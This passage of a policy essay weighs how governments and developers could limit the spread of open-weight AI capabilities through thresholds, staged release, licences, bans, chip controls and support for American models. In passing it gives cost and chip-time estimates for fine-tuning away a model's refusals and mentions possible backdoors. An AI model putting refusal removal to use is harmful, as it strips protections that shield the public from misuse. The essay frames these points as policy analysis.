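The simplest fix is to change the threshold. Raising the EU's to California's 10²⁶ would free many developers from safety duties, including Cursor for both Composer models. The current EU threshold already misses some capable models, and a higher one would miss more. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-4 above the current threshold and the far more capable K2.5 below it. As training becomes more efficient, any fixed threshold will cover more models that are no longer near the frontier and miss more that are dangerous. LexisNexis' *EU AI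 Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) identified distillation and RL as problems for the threshold, and it mentions qualitative criteria and rules aimed at developers as possible alternatives.

A regulator could test capabilities instead, which would treat all kinds of reuse alike. A model that can build exploits is equally dangerous whether its developer trained it, merged it or distilled it. But a developer can't run the tests until the model exists, whereas it can estimate compute before training begins. Scores also depend heavily on how the test is run. Kimi K3 passed between 10.8 and 26.7 per cent of tasks in different versions of Harvey's legal benchmark, so a law that set a limit of 20 per cent would also need to specify the harness and grader. Testing every derivative would be impractical too, because Hugging Face records more than 650,000 of them.

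*The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) proposes combining the two approaches. Whether a modification counts as substantial would depend on both a compute threshold and an assessment of whether the change creates or increases risks. This would cover someone who removes safeguards using little compute, and it fits the Commission's underlying test better than the one-third figure alone. However, companies would be less certain whether their modifications count as substantial. A small company can work out in an afternoon whether it used a third of the donor's compute, but it may need outside help to judge whether its fine-tuning made the model more useful to criminals.

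Some EU rules for AI systems already depend on how a system is used instead of how much compute went into training it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a company can become the provider of a system if it modifies the system in a way that makes it high-risk. A firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants could take on a provider's duties without training anything. This approach suits products with a declared purpose but is less useful for an open-weight model that anyone can use for anything. The duties for most high-risk uses don't start until December 2027.

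Another option is to base companies' duties on their revenue or their total spending on AI research. Regulators would then not need to divide a model's compute between donor and follower. A company like Cursor would have to manage its risks across all its models, whichever donor each one came from. California already does this in part through its $500 million revenue test. However, open release lets small organisations have very capable models. A group that spends $2 million improving K2.5 for cyberattacks would escape any test designed for large companies, and could be more dangerous than most of the companies the test covers.

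In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) doubt that regulators should rely mainly on direct duties for downstream developers, because these developers are too numerous and varied, and heavy duties could discourage useful work. They expect regulators will need to make the original developers reduce the risks of later modification, for example by limiting which changes customers can make. They would add duties for downstream developers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and they also consider voluntary guidance and clearer liability rules.

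This division of work suits closed models better than open ones. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can inspect the training data, refuse a customer and test the result. Moonshot can do none of this for someone who has downloaded K2.5. The developer of an open-weight model can reduce the risk from modification only before release, by testing what others could make of the model, leaving dangerous material out of the training data or withholding the weights.

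## What can governments and developers do about the spread of capabilities?

Governments and developers have fewer options once a model's weights are published, because nobody can recall them. Before release, the developer controls every copy and can test the model, delay it or keep it private. At release, the developer can set terms. After that, governments can pressure the people who use, sell or host copies, limit the supply of chips, or help the people an attacker might harm.

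### Testing, staging and delay

A developer can test what others could build from its model through fine-tuning, merging and distillation. The developer has to pay for these tests, and they can't cover methods that haven't been invented yet.

Governments can test models too. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the framework apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, it leaves out the models that most need early testing, since the developer of a closed model can still correct it after release. The government's testing centre, CAISI, does examine Chinese open-weight models after their release, which warns defenders but is too late to change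 the models.

Developers can also release a model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3, launching it as a hosted service on 15 July and publishing the weights on 27 July (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Until the weights are published, the developer can close an attacker's account, and customers can distil the model only from its written answers. However, a staged release loses the developer some publicity and makes downstream companies wait for the weights.

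A company that delays a release on its own gains only the time until someone else publishes a model at least as good. If Z.ai had held back GLM-5.2 for six months from June, Moonshot would still have published the stronger K3 six weeks into the delay. Delaying GLM-5.3 might have gained more time, because in September CAISI found no open-weight model that matched its cyber capability.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes permanent tiers of access instead of a temporary delay. Anyone could download models meant for learning. More capable models for research and development would require registration, and developers might offer them only as hosted services. The most capable models would never be downloadable, and only vetted organisations could use them, with a record of who did what.

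An independent body would rate each model's capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest of these ratings would set the model's tier. A moderately capable model could therefore be placed in the top tier if it can act for long periods without supervision.

The top tier would block every kind of reuse that needs weights. Much of the burden would fall on outside researchers and start-ups. The scheme would also need wide international agreement, since one developer outside it could supply everyone with weights. Toh and Jain suggest a standards body like the one that publishes internet protocols. But companies follow internet protocols because their products need to work with everyone else's, and an AI developer has no similar reason to follow a rule on access.

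### Should developers withhold the most capable weights?

The main argument for withholding weights is that release can't be undone. As an invented example, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that releasing a model does 10 units of good and a 10 per cent chance that it does 60 units of harm. The expected value of releasing it now is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

Now suppose that waiting six months would use up a tenth of the benefit but show which case is true. The developer would then publish only if the model was safe, and the expected value would be

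0.9 × 9 = 8.1

Waiting is better here even though releasing the model immediately would do more good than harm on average. If the developer could withdraw the weights if problems appeared, it would have much less reason to wait. The argument also depends on the developer learning something useful during the delay and on nobody else publishing an equivalent model first.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) would allow the release of a model only when there is credible evidence that the developer can reduce the risks effectively. They point out that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

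In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a method for assessing how much risk an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, web searches and other tools. The steps are to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, look for evidence of added risk, judge how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and state the assumptions. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps.

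How much a newly released model adds to what attackers can do depends on what they could use instead. GLM-5.3 added a lot to what attackers could do with GLM-5.2, but less to what a skilled team could do with the best closed models.

Open weights also have benefits that a ban on release would remove. Researchers can study a model's internals and repeat each other's experiments, and a hospital can use a model without sending patient records to another company. New companies can compete without paying for pretraining.

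Openly released models also make users less dependent on a few suppliers. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models became unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. An organisation that ran a downloaded model on its own servers could have kept working.

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and is also used by the US military. The comparison holds better for cost and competition than for security, because thousands of programmers can read open-source code and fix its faults, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading a trillion weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open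 systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that American rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in developing them.

In 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, weighed these arguments in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, part of a report. It considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor models and respond. Evidence such as GLM-5.3's working exploits could change that conclusion, at least for cyber capability.

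### Choosing which checkpoints to publish

A developer that releases a model also has to choose which saved checkpoints to publish, and this choice affects how others can reuse the model.

| Published | Further training | Weight arithmetic | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service only | Only if the service offers it | No | From written answers |
| Base model only | Yes, but others must do the post-training | No post-training to transfer | Passes on knowledge, but few post-trained skills |
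| Post-trained model only | Yes | Only with a substitute for the earlier checkpoint | All three forms |
| Both | Yes, from either | Transfers fine-tuning and RL together | All three forms |
| Every stage | Yes, from any stage | Can transfer RL separately | All three forms, and Direct-OPD |

Publishing only the base model makes everyone else pay for post-training, but it also releases the model's knowledge with hardly any refusals.

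Withholding the checkpoint from before RL makes it harder to transfer the effect of that RL to other models. But people can still use the post-trained model, which has the skills it gained from RL. Researchers would lose more than attackers, because researchers need both checkpoints to study what post-training does.

### Licences and records of origin

A licence can forbid dangerous uses, but it may be hard to enforce. Chae and colleagues explain that common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 grant rights too broad to allow limits on use. Some developers put those limits in a separate policy on their websites, but American courts are often sceptical of linked terms that nobody clearly agreed to. Open-source licences also rely on copyright, which requires a human author, so courts might decide that nobody holds copyright in the weights.

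Chae and colleagues recommend licences written for open-weight models that limit how the models can be used. About 18 per cent of the 500 popular models they examined already have similar licences. Such a licence can cover fine-tuned and merged versions fairly clearly, but it is less clear whether a student model trained only on the licensed model's answers counts as a derivative work. Downstream companies have to do most of the work, because they must check the terms of every model in the chain.

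Licences mostly influence companies that want to obey the law. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited it.

Records of where models come from would help people find out which products contain a faulty or untrusted model. In their 20 November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) made 12 recommendations, including a standard for these records and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The records would cover fine-tuning and merging well if each developer filled them in honestly. To cover distillation, they would also have to list the teacher models, which an outsider can't identify by comparing weights. The paperwork would be hardest for small companies that combine many models.

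### Disclosure, procurement and bans

The Trump administration has considered a simpler kind of disclosure. Companies such as Airbnb would have to say on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. The aim is to discourage use of the models without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. When the story appeared on 18 November, it was unclear whether the plan would go ahead. The rule would burden companies little, apart from embarrassing them, but it would not affect anyone who uses a model secretly.

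The House committees want to go further and keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny reports that they would allow a narrow exceptions process. An earlier bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would bar federal agencies from buying or using, without special approval, models from companies tied to China's Communist Party or other foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk.

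Such rules need to define what counts as a Chinese-developed model. Cursor's Composer 2.5 inherited about 15 per cent of its training compute from Moonshot. If any inherited weights count, a federal contractor's programmers couldn't use Composer 2.5. If only models sold by Chinese companies count, an American company could rename a lightly fine-tuned Qwen and sell it to the government.

Procurement limits may still be worthwhile for security, although contractors would have to pay for replacement models. The committees cite research that found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A backdoor in an agency's model could be worse. But these limits protect only the buyer and do little to stop capabilities from spreading, because everyone else can still download the models.

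The release of K3 in July led to a debate about banning Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises an Axios report that officials were looking at measures short of a ban, including procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts what companies can supply to a listed firm without a licence. Listing a developer hasn't stopped Americans from using its published weights. Z.ai is already on the list, yet Harvey's American partners post-trained two of its models.

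Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC that a complete ban is "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available online, and that it could raise free-speech problems under the First Amendment (quoted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*). In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court might treat weights differently, since people can't read them the way they read code. The doubt about whether weights have a human author, which weakens licences, could also weaken a free-speech defence. A rule about what the government buys would probably face fewer free-speech objections than a ban on sharing or downloading files.

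Industry groups oppose limits because companies value cheap models they can adapt. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying that many industries benefit from them (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A ban would probably work on Airbnb and other large companies that regulators can inspect, but it would not stop a criminal who already had a copy.

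### Hosts and defenders

Two kinds of company host open-weight models, and both could have legal duties. One kind, websites such as Hugging Face, distributes the files. These websites could make developers name the model theirs was built from, or remove versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. Removing those versions would stop some casual users from getting them, but copies would remain elsewhere, and safety researchers would lose an easy source of modified models to study.

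Cloud companies run models for customers and rent out chips for training. A government could require them to check customers' identities and watch for attacks. This would work best for the largest models, which few people can run privately. It would also cover much of the rented post-training that companies like Harvey use. It would miss small models run on home computers, as well as private servers and cloud companies in other countries. Cloud companies would pay for the monitoring, and customers would lose some privacy. In 2024, NTIA recommended that government evaluations consider cloud companies and distribution platforms as well as developers.

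Some people expect advanced capabilities to spread whatever governments do, and would focus on preparing for it. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that the cost of reproducing a capability falls too quickly for restrictions to last without intrusive control over computing. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", which society can use to strengthen its defences.

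AISI estimates from its tests that this buffer is four to seven months for cyberattacks. Suppose a new closed model finds a set of flaws, software companies fix them at once, and each hospital installs updates every six months. If the hospitals' update dates are evenly spread and an equivalent open-weight model arrives after four months, two thirds of the hospitals will be safe from attacks on those flaws. Two more months of staged access would protect the rest. In reality, fixes take time to write and some hospitals never install them, so the buffer would need to be longer.

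Preparation is the only one of these measures that helps however the attacker got the model, and it preserves the benefits of open release. But much of the cost falls on possible victims, including hospitals and small towns with few security staff. The House committees recommend sharing more information about threats and strengthening defences. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI, and recommends extending the American lead over China to gain time.

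### What chip controls can still do

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Reusable checkpoints make such controls less effective, to a degree that depends on what someone wants to do with a model. The table gives rough estimates of the H800 chip time needed for different uses, based on the speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume.

| Activity | Chip time |
|---|---|
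| Copying a checkpoint | None |
| Adding a weight difference | Almost none |
| The small fine-tune described earlier | 130 hours |
| Removing GLM-5.3's refusals | 1,500 to 2,900 hours |
| Pretraining Kimi K2 | 275 to 640 years |
| Cursor's added training for Composer 2 | 1,600 to 11,500 years |

According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites an estimate that it would cost $4,400 to cut the model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. Eight rented chips could do this in about one to two weeks, and no export control would prevent it.

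Heavy post-training is much easier to limit. A developer would need about 6,500 to 46,000 of these chips to finish training like Composer 2's in three months. A group that can't get that many can still download K2.5 but can't improve it as much as Cursor did.

Chip controls also limit large-scale use. Running a thousand full-precision copies of Nemotron 3 Ultra at once would take 16,000 H100 chips. That limit matters for a government that wants thousands of agents working at the same time, but not for a criminal who needs one successful attack.

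Controls on American chips won't stop Chinese users from running released models on Chinese chips. Feng reports that Alibaba made its Zhenwu M890 system compatible with K3 around the time the weights came out, and that a platform using Huawei's Ascend 910C chips was also compatible with it. China's capacity to use its models therefore depends partly on how many of these chips its companies can make.

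The controls can still have a large effect on the first development of a model. If a chip shortage delays a Chinese donor model by six months, everyone waiting to build on it is delayed by up to six months too, unless someone else releases an equally good model first. Distillation from American models can also shorten the delay. The controls also cost chip companies sales. If Cheung and Wang are right that the shortage encourages Chinese developers to publish their weights, the controls may increase open release.

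### Promoting American donors

Many American politicians want the United States to compete with Chinese open-weight models by producing better ones. In October 2026 the three models that handled the most tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. American alternatives include Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and the start-up Thinking Machines' Inkling.

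The two House committee chairmen asked President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products. In early September, Congress advanced a bill that would promote the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

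Another approach is to reduce the legal risks of releasing models openly. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights. A safe harbor usually protects developers from some legal claims if they meet certain conditions.

Taxpayers would pay for free computing. The $5 billion that Congress provided for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment would cover the training of 25 frontier open-weight models, at Kotasthane and colleagues' figure of $200 million per model.

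The House committees also propose measures to slow Chinese developers, including penalties for illicit distillation. IANS reports that the chairmen want more scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories. Bot Mutiny puts that trade at about $500 million a year, citing a Forbes figure in the committees' report. These measures could make it harder for Chinese developers to train the next donor model, but they would not affect models that are already public.

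Promoting American open-weight models can work against US restrictions on selling chips to China, because it makes the results of training available to people who lack the chips. Anyone in China could download an American donor model, fine-tune it, distil it and use it offline, just as Americans do with Kimi and Qwen. That includes military laboratories that can't buy enough advanced chips to pretrain a model themselves.

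This conflict becomes more serious as the American model gets better. If the model only matches the best Chinese open-weight model, it gives attackers and Chinese developers little they don't already have, but American companies could still switch to it and depend less on China. If it is much better, it will win more users but also spread new capabilities to everyone else.

The government could limit the conflict by attaching conditions to federal computing time. It could require a developer to test what others could turn the model into, leave the most dangerous biological material out of pretraining, and give defenders access before publishing the weights. It could also ask developers to publish only models that are no more capable of cyberattack than the best open-weight model already available. This limit would put American models at a disadvantage in cybersecurity work, where many companies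 want the strongest model they can get.
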